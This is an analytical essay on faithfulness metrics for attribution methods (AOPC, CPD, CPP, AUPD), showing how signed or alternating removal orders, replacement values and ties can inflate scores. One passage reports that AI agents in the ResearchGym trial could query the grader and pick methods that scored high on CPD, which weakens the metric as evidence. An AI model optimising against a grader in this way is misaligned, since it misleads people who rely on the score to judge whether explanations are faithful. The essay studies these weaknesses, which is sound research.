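On SST2, all methods score between 23.5 and 54.9 when they use magnitude order. Sorting leave-one-out by signed score instead adds 116 points, several times the range between methods. Comparing signed leave-one-out with the gradient norm would therefore show a large advantage for leave-one-out, most of which would disappear if both used magnitude order. Madsen and colleagues leave readers to decide whether such a comparison is fair.

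The pattern holds well beyond these two datasets. With the smaller of two RoBERTa models, integrated gradients scores higher in signed order on 15 of the 16 datasets. The exception is CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical and signed order scores slightly lower (27.5 against 29.8). With the larger model, signed order scores higher on CoLA too (55.4 against 37.5).

### Why the score passes 100%

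The formula gives more than 100% exactly when $\bar p$ is below $b_{\text{end}}$, meaning the model does worse on average during the run than it does with no words left. A magnitude order should rarely produce this result because it removes evidence on both sides. That tends to leave the model near chance, which is right about half the time on a two-class task. A signed order removes the words that support the predicted label and keeps the ones that oppose it, so the model starts to predict the opposite label with confidence, which makes it almost always wrong.

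The published figures show how far this goes on SST2. For signed leave-one-out, the numerator of the formula is 51.6 percentage points and the score is 171.3%, so the denominator must be about 30 points. A model that always gives the most common label is right 51% of the time. If the fully masked model does about that well, the averages over the run are roughly these:

| Order | Average accuracy on SST2 |
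|---|---|
| Random | 81% |
| Leave-one-out, magnitude | 65% |
| Fully masked text, for comparison | 51% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 30% |

By the same arithmetic, a more realistic ceiling is about 245%, which would be the score if accuracy fell from 94% to zero at the first step and stayed there until the last step.

Keeping the sign has a milder effect on bAbI-2 because the model's performance is already low under magnitude order and can't fall much further. The questions have more than two possible answers, and always giving the most common one is right only 19% of the time. With leave-one-out, magnitude order lowers average performance to about 20%, and signed order lowers it to about 8%. Madsen and colleagues take the high faithfulness scores under magnitude order as a hint that only a few words are critical in this task.

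Signed and magnitude scores on the same dataset share a denominator, so the gap between them isn't caused by signed scores exceeding the 100% ceiling. Exceeding it does make scores hard to compare across datasets, though. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, signed leave-one-out reaches 323.1%, but the raw difference from random masking is 26.3 points, about half of what it is on SST2. The percentage is high because random masking barely keeps the model above its fully masked performance, so the denominator is only 8 points. Madsen and colleagues also report the raw differences because the 100% ceiling holds only for magnitude orders.

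### How close signed order comes to the best order

Beam search, which Zhou and Shah used on film reviews, gives an idea of how much better a ranking could score. Madsen and colleagues ran it keeping ten partial orders at every step. They skipped the four datasets with the longest texts because the number of model runs grows with the square of the text length.

Signed leave-one-out scores close to beam search on SST2 (171.3 against 187.3) and bAbI-2 (136.0 against 139.2), and higher on BoolQ (323.1 against 261.4). It can score higher because beam search only approximates the best order and can discard a partial order that would have led to a better full one. The search may also optimise something slightly different from the final score, if it maximises the drop in the model's confidence while the score counts wrong answers.

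Recomputation probably helps signed leave-one-out here, because measuring every remaining word again after each 10% is masked, then masking the most supportive ones, is a coarse search for the best order. Jang and colleagues rank their readings only once, at the start, so the sizes of the sign effect in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

### When the signs are wrong

Keeping the signs has the opposite effect on input times gradient, lowering the score on all 16 datasets with the smaller model. On half of them, masking in the signed order scores worse than masking at random. Input times gradient multiplies each input value by the gradient at the real input. Integrated gradients uses the same product but averages the gradient over points between the baseline and the real input, with 20 points in this experiment. Madsen and colleagues call the result surprising because the two methods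 are so closely related, and they don't settle on an explanation.

The most likely explanation is that the method's scores have informative sizes but unreliable signs. If the sizes were right and the signs were random, signed order would mask about half of the important words first and leave the other half until the end. It would do better than random masking early in the run and worse later, and these differences would roughly cancel. Magnitude order would be unaffected. The experimental results are close to this pattern. On ten of the 16 datasets, the signed score is between −16 and 10, while the magnitude score is clearly positive on all 16.

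On SST2 the signs may be worse than random signs, since the 95% confidence interval around −12.2 stays below zero. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a word's input value, but masking the word is a large change, and the output can easily rise for the first and fall for the second. Integrated gradients samples gradients at points between an input of zeros and the actual input, which may be why its signs are more reliable. Both methods measure effects relative to an input of zeros while the test inserts a mask token, so that mismatch alone can't explain the difference between them.

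Some indirect evidence suggests that direction is harder to determine than size. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) deleted sentences from BoolQ prompts and compared how different language models responded internally. For a representative pair of models, the size of the response agreed well ($r^2 = 0.86$), but its alignment with the direction that separates the two answers agreed much less ($r^2 = 0.20$). This doesn't show that either model's attributions have the wrong sign, because the same sentence can push two models toward opposite answers.

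So the signs can raise or lower a signed ranking's score a lot, depending on how accurate they are. A low score in signed order doesn't by itself show that a method picked the wrong features, because the signs may be wrong instead. Scoring the magnitude order as well would help to tell these two failures apart.

### Newer tests on language models

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) removes words in order of absolute score when it computes comprehensiveness. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also sorts by absolute score in deletion and insertion tests on models that reason about images and text.

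In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the change in a language model's log-probability for a fixed response into signed scores for the prompt tokens. They rank tokens by signed score for one deletion metric, and for another they set negative scores to zero before ranking. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks by the first metric and on 11 by the second. Both rankings put the tokens with positive scores first and differ only in how they order the rest. Without a run in magnitude order, it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the signs.

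The way Liang and colleagues process the deletion curve also limits how much keeping the sign can change the score. They rescale the curve so that the full prompt scores 1 and the fully masked prompt scores 0, cut off anything outside that range, and don't let the curve rise again once it has fallen. In the film review example, the output was 10 with all four words and 8 with none, so 10 becomes 1 and 8 becomes 0.

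| Order | Raw outputs | Processed curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 10, 6, 4, 3, 8 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| Magnitude | 10, 15, 11, 9, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.7 |

A lower average is better, so signed order still scores better than magnitude order, by 0.5. Rescaling without the cut-off would have given a gap of 2.2. The cut-off narrows the gap by removing both signed order's benefit from pushing the output below 8 and magnitude order's penalty for the jump to 15. With this processing, no ranking can pass the ceiling as leave-one-out did on SST2, and a paper that tested one method with and without signs would probably report a smaller sign effect than Madsen and colleagues did.

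## What does adding up every step's change fix?

CPD (Cumulative Prediction Difference) avoids the cancellation seen in the eight-feature model by dropping the minus sign from every step before adding. Jang and colleagues define it on the model's full list of class probabilities, $F(x)$, together with a companion, CPP (Cumulative Prediction Preservation):

$$\text{CPD}_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left\lVert F(x^{\uparrow}_k) - F(x^{\uparrow}_{k+1}) \right\rVert_1 \qquad \text{CPP}_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left\lVert F(x^{\downarrow}_k) - F(x^{\downarrow}_{k+1}) \right\rVert_1$$

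Here $x^{\uparrow}_k$ is the input without its $k$ strongest features and $x^{\downarrow}_k$ is the input without its $k$ weakest, both ranked by absolute score. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. A good attribution has a high CPD, because removing its strongest features should change the probabilities a lot, and a low CPP, because removing its weakest features should change them little.

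### The computation

1. Compute the attribution once and take absolute values.
2. Sort the features from largest to smallest.
3. Put the replacement value in place of the first feature, run the model and note the size of the change.
4. Replace the next feature, leave the earlier ones replaced, and note the size of the change from the previous output.
5. Stop after $K$ features and add up the sizes. For CPP, start from the other end of the list.

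The film review has a single output instead of a list of probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Word removed | Output | Size of step | CPD so far | Absolute net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | – | 0 | 0 |
| boring | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| superb | 11 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| funny | 9 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| warm | 8 | 1 | 12 | 2 |

After two removals, the net change is close to zero, but CPD is 9. CPP after removing two words, "warm" and "funny", is 3. An unsigned method that reported only the strengths 4, 2, 1 and 5 would produce the same order and the same scores, so the test uses the same kind of ranking for both kinds of method.

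The attribution explains one class, but CPD adds up the absolute changes in probability across all classes. With two classes this only doubles the total, but with more it can matter. Suppose a model recognises activities from body sensors, and the attribution explains "walking". Removing one reading moves 0.3 of probability from "sitting" to "lying" and leaves "walking" unchanged. That step adds 0.6 to the total, although a correct attribution for "walking" gives the reading a score of about zero.

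### What follows from the formula

CPD is the distance the output travels, and net change is the distance between its start and its end. By the triangle inequality, the first is never smaller than the second:

$$\text{CPD}_K \ge \left\lVert F(x) - F(x^{\uparrow}_K) \right\rVert_1$$

For a single output, CPD is the total rise plus the total fall, and absolute net change is the difference between them. CPD is therefore larger by twice the smaller of the rise and the fall. The review's output rises by a total of 5 and falls by 7, so CPD is 12 and absolute net change is 2, a difference of 10.

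When a test removes several features at once, it merges neighbouring steps. By the same inequality, this can lower the total or leave it the same, but never raise it. Removing the review's four words two at a time moves the output from 10 to 11 to 8, for a total of 4, while removing all four together gives 2, the net change. Groups of three need not score below groups of two, since they stop at different points. Each step requires a run of the model, so grouping saves computation on images and long records, but changes within each group can again cancel out. Grouping also makes every method look better on CPP, where lower is better.

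Very small steps have the opposite problem. If a probability moves up or down by 0.002 at random at each of 100 irrelevant steps, the net change is typically about 0.02, but the sizes of the changes add up to 0.2. A CPD value is therefore hard to interpret without the value for a random order on the same model.

In an additive model with an unbounded output, CPD is the sum of $|c_i|$ over the removed features, in any order. The strongest $K$ and the weakest $N-K$ together make up the whole input, which ties the two metrics together:

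$$\text{CPD}_K + \text{CPP}_{N-K} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} |c_i|$$

For the review with $K=2$, this is 9 + 3 = 12. If a test removed exactly half of the features from each end, CPP would give no information beyond CPD. A probability behaves differently because it saturates. The same evidence changes it less near 0 or 1, so the order of removal matters, and a method can exploit that.

### Restoring the order within the top K

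The most detailed criticism of CPD is in *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), whose six authors include all three who introduced CPD. *Delta-XAI* studies models that update their prediction every hour. A doctor who sees a patient's sepsis risk rise from 10% to 50% wants to know what raised it, so *Delta-XAI* subtracts the earlier prediction from the later one and applies 14 existing attribution methods to the difference.

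Kim and colleagues list three limitations of CPD and CPP. The metrics don't account for the ranking among the top $K$ features or for how a reading's score changes as the time window slides forward, and they use only the ranking of the scores, not their size. The first limitation holds exactly only for additive models, but it is easy to see in the review, where every full run ends at 12.

Jang and colleagues had suggested varying $K$ to judge the whole ranking. AUPD, the area under the prediction difference, does this for every $K$ up to the limit and averages:

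$$\text{AUPD}_K = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\text{CPD}_k + \text{CPD}_{k-1}\right)$$

To see why averaging brings the order back, let $d_j$ be the size of the change at step $j$. An early step is part of almost every partial total, and the last step is part of only one. Collecting terms gives

$$\text{AUPD}_K = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(1 - \frac{2j-1}{2K}\right) d_j$$

With four removals, the weights are 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The best order now puts the largest steps first, for the same reason that signed order was best for AOPC.

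| Order | Sizes of steps | CPD | AUPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 12 | 7.75 |
| Signed | 4, 2, 1, 5 | 12 | 5.75 |
| Weakest first | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 4.25 |

AUPP does the same for CPP, so a large change when the very weakest feature leaves costs the most.

The two can disagree badly on real attributions. The table shows results over 50 removals on Delayed Spike, a synthetic dataset in which the label turns positive two time steps after a spike in one feature. Results are in thousandths, as they are throughout *Delta-XAI*. The last column is AUPD divided by CPD, which gives the average position at which the output moved.

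| Method | CPD | AUPD | Average position of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 426.7 | 114.5 | 37th removal |
| TIMING | 327.3 | 199.7 | 20th |
| SWING | 318.0 | 252.2 | 11th |
| Integrated gradients | 290.7 | 246.7 | 8th |
| DeepLIFT | 290.0 | 251.3 | 7th |
| AFO | 256.7 | 189.3 | 14th |

WinIT scores past readings by their delayed effect on later predictions. AFO replaces a reading with values from other training records, and SWING is the paper's new variant of integrated gradients. WinIT ranks first on CPD and last on AUPD. Someone who looked only at WinIT's ten highest-ranked readings would probably have missed most of what changed the model's predictions.

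For the sliding window, Kim and colleagues average a reading's scores over the windows around its time step and compute CPD and CPP from the averages, calling the results MPD and MPP. On their main hospital task, WinIT beats SWING on MPD (24.9 to 22.3) but loses to it on CPD (19.6 to 23.9), so the averaging can also change which method does better.

To test the scores' magnitudes, they correlate the $K$ highest and $K$ lowest scores with the output changes caused by removing those features. (The published formula lists the lowest scores in the reverse of their removal order, probably a slip in the notation.) In the review, the correct strengths 5, 4, 2 and 1 equal the changes at each step, so the correlation over a full run is perfect. Strengths of 5, 4.9, 0.2 and 0.1 rank the features in the same order, so CPD and AUPD are unchanged, but the correlation falls to 0.96. On the hospital data,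 the correlation is 0.40 for SWING, 0.17 for integrated gradients and 0.08 for Extrmask. In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues make the same criticism of removal tests for images and propose a score that accounts for magnitude.

### The replacement value

In a linear model, replacing a value $x_i$ with $r_i$ changes the output by $|w_i|\,|x_i - r_i|$. CPD therefore grows with the distance between the readings and their replacements. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by scoring SWING attributions on MIMIC-III hospital records with three replacement values.

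| Replacement value | CPD | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 28.12 | 0.840 |
| Average | 14.85 | 0.222 |
| Forward fill (the last earlier reading) | 12.98 | 0.093 |

The out-of-distribution score is the error of a generative model on the altered records, so a high value means that they look unlike real ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that zeros and averages exaggerate the changes, and they use forward fill from then on. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* gives a similar warning about setting pixels to zero, and fills the gaps with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. (The main results in *Delta-XAI* give SWING a CPD of 23.87 on the same database, also with forward fill, so some setting presumably differs and the values are safest to compare within one table.)

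More realistic inputs are only one possible reason for the lower CPD, because forward fill also removes less information. If a patient's heart rate has been 120 for six hours, forward fill replaces the latest reading with 120, and the output doesn't change even if the model relies heavily on that number. The test then measures the importance of the latest change in a reading rather than of the reading itself. That may be what a doctor wants when a risk score has just changed, but it is harder to justify as a way to explain the current score.

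The choice of replacement value can change how methods rank, because it lowers their CPDs by different factors. In Jang and colleagues' test on MIMIC-III with 10% of readings removed, TimeX++ beats ContraLSP when the replacements are zeros (0.074 to 0.051) but loses when they are averages (0.017 to 0.048). These four scores have standard errors of 0.006 or less. TIMING leads integrated gradients by 0.048 with zeros but by only 0.007 with averages, which is less than one standard error. With averages, TIMING also ties with GradSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP.

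An outside group has since used CPD as a target for AI agents. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents the code, data and grading scripts of five published papers, including TIMING, but withheld each paper's new method and asked the agents to find a better one. Before the trial, the researchers put the withheld methods back and reproduced the published scores with small deviations, which independently supports those scores. An agent running on GPT-5 then had three attempts. One row of the table shows its best run, and the other two match the figures that Jang and colleagues published for an activity-sensor dataset.

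| Method | CPD, average | CPD, zero |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |
| TIMING | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.448 | 0.573 |

The agent easily beats TIMING with averages but loses even to plain integrated gradients with zeros. Garikaparthi and colleagues count the run as surpassing the published method, with an overall score of 1.07, which is the mean of the ratios for averages (1.27) and zeros (0.87). The agents could also call the grader while they worked and pick methods that scored a high CPD, so a high CPD is weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful.

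### The bottom of the ranking

*Perturbation Effect* (Simic, Sabol and Veas, 2022) is a forerunner of CPP. It shows that the usual test on time series, which disturbs the top-ranked features and looks for a fall in performance, can mislead unless it also considers the low-ranked ones, because a classifier that reacts to almost any disturbance would make even a poor ranking look good. Its Perturbation Effect Size includes the low-ranked features in the score. The argument concerns which features to disturb, whereas CPD changes how to add up the effects, so the two ideas complement each other.

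Newer papers combine results from both ends of the ranking into one number. *AnchorMoE* (2026) takes the difference in lost accuracy between removing the most relevant segments first and removing the least relevant first. *NVExplain* (2026) does the same with AOPC for forecasts. Taking the difference helps prevent a high score when the model is fragile to any removal, but opposite effects can still cancel at either end of the ranking.

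*Delta-XAI* reports CPD and CPP separately, and comparing them gives an unexpected result. The task below is to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die within 24 hours. Each run removes 50 readings and fills each gap with the last earlier value (forward fill).

| Method | CPD (higher is better) | CPP (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 |
| TimeX | 16.99 | 50.34 |
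| Extrmask | 16.66 | 29.91 |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 |

For every method except SWING, including the nine not shown here, removing the 50 lowest-ranked readings changed the prediction more than removing the 50 highest-ranked. The same happened on a second hospital dataset, where the task is to predict sepsis. A correct ranking by magnitude cannot produce this result in an additive model.

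A mismatch between the baseline and the replacement value probably explains part of it. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives a score of zero to any reading whose value is zero. Forward fill replaces that zero with an earlier value, and the prediction may move a lot. SWING uses the window from one hour earlier as its baseline, which is close to what forward fill puts in. In an ablation with a 24-hour gap between predictions, removing the past-window baseline worsened SWING's CPP from 60.3 to 80.6 but hardly changed its CPD (41.1 to 40.6), which fits this explanation. Some of SWING's lead may therefore come from using a baseline close to the test's replacement values.

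Jang and colleagues found that Extrmask had a lower CPD than integrated gradients on all six real datasets they tried, but in this table it has a higher one. The task, the network and the replacement value all differ, so it isn't clear which of them reversed the order. On the sepsis data, integrated gradients again has the higher CPD, at 2.68 compared with 1.16 for Extrmask.

### Features that matter together

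A defender of mask methods can object that CPD is the wrong test for them, because it removes readings one by one, while an optimiser chooses a mask for the combined effect of its readings. The objection has some force for time series. *TimeSliver* (2026) notes that the useful information in a series often spreads over many time steps, and it tests a ranking by keeping the top-ranked points and retraining the model on them. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) goes further and argues that one score per reading cannot express how a value at one time influences another variable later.

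The model that adds 3 points if either "great" or "superb" is present, and 1 for "funny", shows when the objection applies. A mask chosen for its joint effect removes "great" and "superb", giving a CPD of 0 after one removal and 3 after two. A ranking that starts with "funny" and then "great" has a CPD of 1 at both steps. CPD therefore undervalues the joint choice at $K=1$ but rewards it at $K=2$. In general, CPD is never below the net change, so it includes a set's joint effect once the whole set has been removed.

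The test can stop too early, as seems to have happened with ContraLSP on MIMIC-III. Its CPD is only 0.051 after about 150 removals, but masking its top 20%, about 300 readings, lowers the predicted class's probability by 12.7 percentage points on average. With two classes, that drop implies a CPD of at least 0.254, about five times the value at 150 removals. One likely reason for the low early value is that a mask gives nearly equal scores to everything it selects, so the first 50 readings are close to an arbitrary sample of the set. Integrated gradients already had a CPD of 0.549 at about 150 removals, and the published figures don't show whether ContraLSP would catch up.

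Jang and colleagues instead use CPP to answer the mask methods, reporting that readings these methods rank as unimportant still move the prediction considerably. CPP also works one reading at a time, but the sufficiency test on the same data removes everything outside the top fifth at once, and it too shifted the class probability far more for Extrmask and ContraLSP than for integrated gradients. A focus on joint effects therefore doesn't explain the masks' poor results on this data, because the readings they leave out also have a joint effect. The weakness may not be general, because Extrmask has a lower CPP than integrated gradients on the *Delta-XAI* mortality task.

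## How can alternating positive and negative features inflate a score?

CPD is meant to remove features in order of absolute score. A signed method could instead use its signs to alternate between supporting and opposing features, removing the strongest supporting one, then the strongest opposing one, then the next supporting one. The output would swing back and forth, and every swing would add to the total. Jang and colleagues warn that this order can inflate CPD and say that signed methods "should avoid using attribution signs to manipulate point ordering".

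Jang and colleagues state the warning in one sentence and report no experiment on it, so only arithmetic supports it so far. Neither their appendices nor the front page of their released code describes a run with an alternating order. The closest result is the signed-order run of integrated gradients, which lowered CPD, but signed order removes the supporting readings first, so the prediction is unlikely to swing back and forth. Testing an alternating order should take little effort, because they have published their trained models for every dataset except MIMIC-III, which has restricted access.

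### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, a two-class model gives its predicted class log-odds of 2, which is a probability of 0.88. Three features contribute +3 each and three contribute −2 each. Contributions add on the log-odds scale, so removing a +3 feature lowers the log-odds by 3 and removing a −2 feature raises them by 2. The test removes four features.

| Step | Magnitude order | Log-odds | Probability | Alternating order | Log-odds | Probability |
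|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 0.88 | – | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | +3 | −1 | 0.27 | +3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | +3 | −4 | 0.02 | −2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | +3 | −7 | 0.001 | +3 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −2 | −5 | 0.007 | −2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Total movement | | 11 | 0.89 | | 10 | 2.07 |

The alternating order scores more than twice as high when measured in probability. (CPD sums over both classes, which doubles the figures to 1.77 and 4.13.) But the alternating order is the worse ranking, because it puts a feature of strength 2 ahead of features of strength 3 and leaves one of the three strongest features out of the top four.

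Attributions computed for the probability, which CPD measures, give the same ranking as attributions for the log-odds, where the strengths are 3 and 2. Leave-one-out scores the supporting features at +0.61 and the opposing ones at −0.10. SHAP gives +0.41 and −0.21, and integrated gradients gives +0.61 and −0.41.

A random order would score 1.17 on average here, so the correct ranking does worse than chance. The alternating order has the highest possible total. AUPD, which averages CPD over every cutoff, has the same problem, scoring 0.70 for magnitude order and 1.10 for the alternating order.

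### What the inflation depends on

The first removal is the same in both orders and moves the probability by 0.61. Little probability is then left to lose, so removing a second supporting feature moves it by only 0.25 and a third by 0.02. Removing an opposing feature second instead moves the probability by 0.46, and raises it enough that removing the next supporting feature moves it by 0.61 again. If the probability only falls, its total movement can't exceed its starting value of 0.88, however many features the test removes, but if it keeps reversing, it can move by almost 1 at every step.

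Log-odds have no lower bound, and on that scale the better ranking again scores higher, 11 to 10. A random order also averages 10, so alternating does no better than chance. A correct magnitude order maximises CPD on any additive model with an unbounded output, so an alternating order can beat it only if the output saturates or the features interact.

Saturation also has to be strong enough to matter. If we divide every number in the example by ten, the log-odds start at 0.2 and stay in the middle of the range, where the probability curve is almost straight. Magnitude order then scores better, 0.264 to 0.249.

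An interaction between features can inflate a faithfulness score even when the output doesn't saturate. Suppose a review scorer adds 4 points when "truly" and "great" are both present and subtracts 1.5 for "slow". SHAP gives the three words 2, 2 and −1.5. In magnitude order, removing "truly" changes the output by 4 points, and then removing "great" changes nothing because the bonus needed both words, so the total is 4. Removing "truly" and then "slow" changes the output by 4 and then 1.5, for a total of 5.5. The sign matters less in this case, since a word worth +1.5 would have given the same total as "slow". The total is higher because the second order skips a feature that has already lost its effect, and alternating signs is one way to do that.

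The hospital models probably saturate. Jang and colleagues plot four patients whose predicted probabilities of death are 0.020, 0.081, 0.625 and 0.898. When the probability is 0.020, a small piece of evidence moves it about a thirteenth as far as it would at 0.5.

The published scores don't show whether alternating would raise CPD on real data. If every class's probability moved in only one direction during a run, CPD could not exceed 2, so a higher value would prove that at least one probability had reversed direction. The highest published average is 1.83, for TIMING on a convolutional network over 100 removals. Individual records could still exceed 2, and a run that scores below 2 can also contain reversals.

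### Orders that alternate on their own

Correctly sorting features by the absolute value of their contributions sometimes produces alternating signs, as when the four strongest contributions are +3.0, −2.9, +2.8 and −2.7. Starting again from log-odds of 2, the probability moves by 2.36 in total. If all four contributions were positive with the same magnitudes, it would move by only 0.88. In both cases the attribution is perfect and the log-odds move by 11.4 in total.

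Inputs with balanced evidence can therefore reach much higher CPD scores than one-sided inputs. They count for more in a dataset average, so a method that ranks features well on balanced inputs could beat one that does better on all other inputs.

AOPC has a similar problem across models. Edin and colleagues show that the lowest and highest AOPC any ranking can reach depend on the model's inner workings, so scores from different models aren't comparable. They normalise the metric to correct for this. CPD could be normalised in the same way, but this would require a search for the limits on every input. Normalising would make scores comparable across inputs, but it would not remove the inflation. In the worked example, the alternating order reaches the upper limit, so it would score 1.0 and magnitude order would score 0.39.

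Nor does a method have to know the signs in order to alternate. Take a greedy procedure that always removes whichever feature currently moves the probability most:

1. It starts with a +3, which moves the probability by 0.61, against 0.10 for a −2.
2. It then prefers a −2, by 0.46 to 0.25.
3. Next comes another +3, by 0.61 to 0.22.
4. Last comes another −2, by 0.38 to 0.11.

This is the alternating order, even though the procedure didn't use the signs. The procedure is reasonably defensible because each feature it picked was the most influential one at that step. But from the second step on, it measures influence on a partly erased input, so a user who wants to know what mattered in the original input would get the wrong list. The order alone doesn't show whether someone interleaved the signs on purpose, optimised the metric or had an input with balanced evidence.

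### Taking absolute values before ranking

The obvious defence is for the evaluator, rather than the method's developer, to take the absolute values of the scores and sort them. Kim and colleagues do this for all directional attributions, "for fairness". In the worked example, the scores +3 and −2 become 3 and 2, so the features can only be ordered by magnitude. This takes no extra effort and prevents the inflation that Jang and colleagues warn about, provided the scores are the ones the method actually computed.

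Taking absolute values doesn't prevent this, because a method can encode any removal order in the sizes of its scores. Suppose it gives the three supporting features scores of 6, 4 and 2 and the three opposing features scores of 5, 3 and 1. All six scores are already positive, so taking absolute values changes nothing. The test removes the features in alternating order and gives a score of 2.07.

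This works because CPD depends only on the ranking, a property Zhou and Shah call value-agnostic. Their beam search on film reviews looks for the order that scores best, then reports the ranks as if they were strengths. A cheating method would do the same without disclosing it. The search is efficient for any metric that is a sum of terms, each of which depends only on the features ranked so far. CPD has this form, so the search could optimise it directly. With a beam of one, it would be the greedy procedure above.

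A test that uses only the ranks therefore can't enforce the rule, because it can't distinguish a disguised alternating order from a genuine unsigned attribution. Someone who tunes a method to score well on CPD, as the AI agents in the ResearchGym trial could, might also produce such an order unintentionally.

Optimising for a metric doesn't always make it a worse measure. Zhou and Shah checked their search for signs of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it, and mostly didn't find them. They also tested a metric the search had not optimised, the share of words that must be removed before the decision flips, which was 25.2% for the search's rankings and 28.1% for LIME's. But the search had optimised comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which don't reward making the prediction swing back and forth. In the worked example, the alternating order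 has an AOPC of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for magnitude order, so an explanation tuned to CPD could do badly on other metrics.

Checking the sizes of the scores as well as their ranks helps detect alternating, but only if output changes are measured on the right scale. The correlation that Kim and colleagues compute between scores and output changes could serve this purpose, though it was not designed to. For the top four features in the example, it fails when the steps are measured in probabilities, because the disguised scores 6, 5, 4 and 3 correlate with their steps at 0.61 and the true strengths at only 0.51. With steps in log-odds, the true strengths correlate perfectly and the disguised scores at 0.45. Other disguised scores could raise this to about 0.71 at most, because the scores have to fall from one feature to the next while the steps go 3, 2, 3, 2.

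### Breaking ties at random

Ties leave a smaller gap in the rule. If the contributions are +3, +3, −3 and −3, every order is a valid magnitude order. From log-odds of 2, the total movement in probability is 0.24 if both opposing features are removed first and 2.45, about ten times as much, if the features alternate, starting with a supporting one. Many sorting routines keep tied items in their original order, so a method that outputs its features already interleaved would keep its advantage.

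Ties are likely in practice. If mask methods give opposing features no importance, as Jang and colleagues report, those features are all tied at the bottom of the ranking, and CPP removes the lowest-ranked features first.

The remedy is to shuffle the features before sorting and average the score over several shuffles, which gives 1.29 in the example. This protects better against accidental inflation than deliberate inflation, because adding 0.001 to a few chosen scores is enough to break the ties.

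Tie-breaking could decide a comparison, as other small details have. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compares three attribution methods on images of handwritten digits, using a faithfulness score for which lower is better. When uniform noise replaced the removed pixels, layer-wise relevance propagation came last with 25.19 and saliency, a gradient method, came first with 20.23. When blurring was used instead, relevance propagation came first with 19.31 and saliency scored 22.96. Both replacements are common, so a paper could use either without drawing comment. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat the choice of such settings as an optimisation problem, in which someone searches the accepted options for the one that most favours a chosen method.

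Randomising can go further than exact ties. Zhou and Shah add random noise to the ranks and rescore the explanation, reasoning that a score that depends on one precise order should fall sharply when neighbouring features swap places. Their search-based rankings lost only slightly more than the others. The extreme version treats the whole top four as tied. Averaged over all orders of the same four features, the alternating selection drops from 2.07 to 1.36 and the magnitude selection rises from 0.89 to 1.21. Most of the gap disappears, but the alternating selection still wrongly scores higher because having two features of each sign gives it more chances to reverse. Shuffling also discards the order within the top four, which a good attribution should get credit for.

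### Scoring log-odds

Measuring the steps in log-odds addresses the cause of the inflation in the worked example. If the model is additive in log-odds, this removes the inflation completely.

There is precedent for leaving out softmax, the last step, which turns logits into probabilities. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes that DeepLIFT's developers recommend computing attributions for the logits to avoid saturation.

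However, raw logits are not a safe substitute for log-odds. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) points out that adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the added amount depends on the input, the gradients of the logits change even though the model's predictions don't. With CPD, a network could then accumulate large steps in its logits while its predictions stayed the same. Log-odds avoid this because they depend only on differences between logits, so the added amount cancels out.

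The main limit is that saturation can also happen earlier in the network. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* studied saturation in the logits and describes softmax as a possible further source. Suppose a hidden unit computes what the example called the probability, and the model's log-odds are 4 times that value, minus 2. The log-odds then move by 3.54 in magnitude order and 8.27 in alternating order, so the wrong ranking still scores higher, by the same ratio as before. The "truly great" interaction would also remain after the change of scale if the points in that model were log-odds.

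Log-odds also give a lot of weight to changes that few users care about. A fall in probability from 0.1% to 0.001% changes the log-odds by 4.6, about twice as much as a rise from 50% to 90%. A ranking could score well by pushing an already negligible probability further down.

Attribution rankings also depend on which output is being explained. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) explains the same generated token through its logit, its log-probability and its probability, and compares the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens. The rank correlations are between 0.47 and 0.62, and the top five tokens overlap by 43 to 60%. A test that measures log-odds with attributions computed for probabilities would therefore penalise a method for explaining a different output, so the attributions have to be recomputed for log-odds.

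Recomputing them also affects methods differently. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods of the Grad-CAM family tended to do better when they explained probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better on logits. A scale chosen to protect against alternating might therefore favour one side of a comparison for an unrelated reason.

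Reporting both scales would at least make this visible. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks methods across many settings rather than one. This makes it harder to get a good result by picking a convenient setting, but it doesn't identify which setting is right. In the worked example, each order does better on one scale, so averaging the ranks over the two would tie a correct ranking with an inflated one.

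### Reporting net change beside cumulative change

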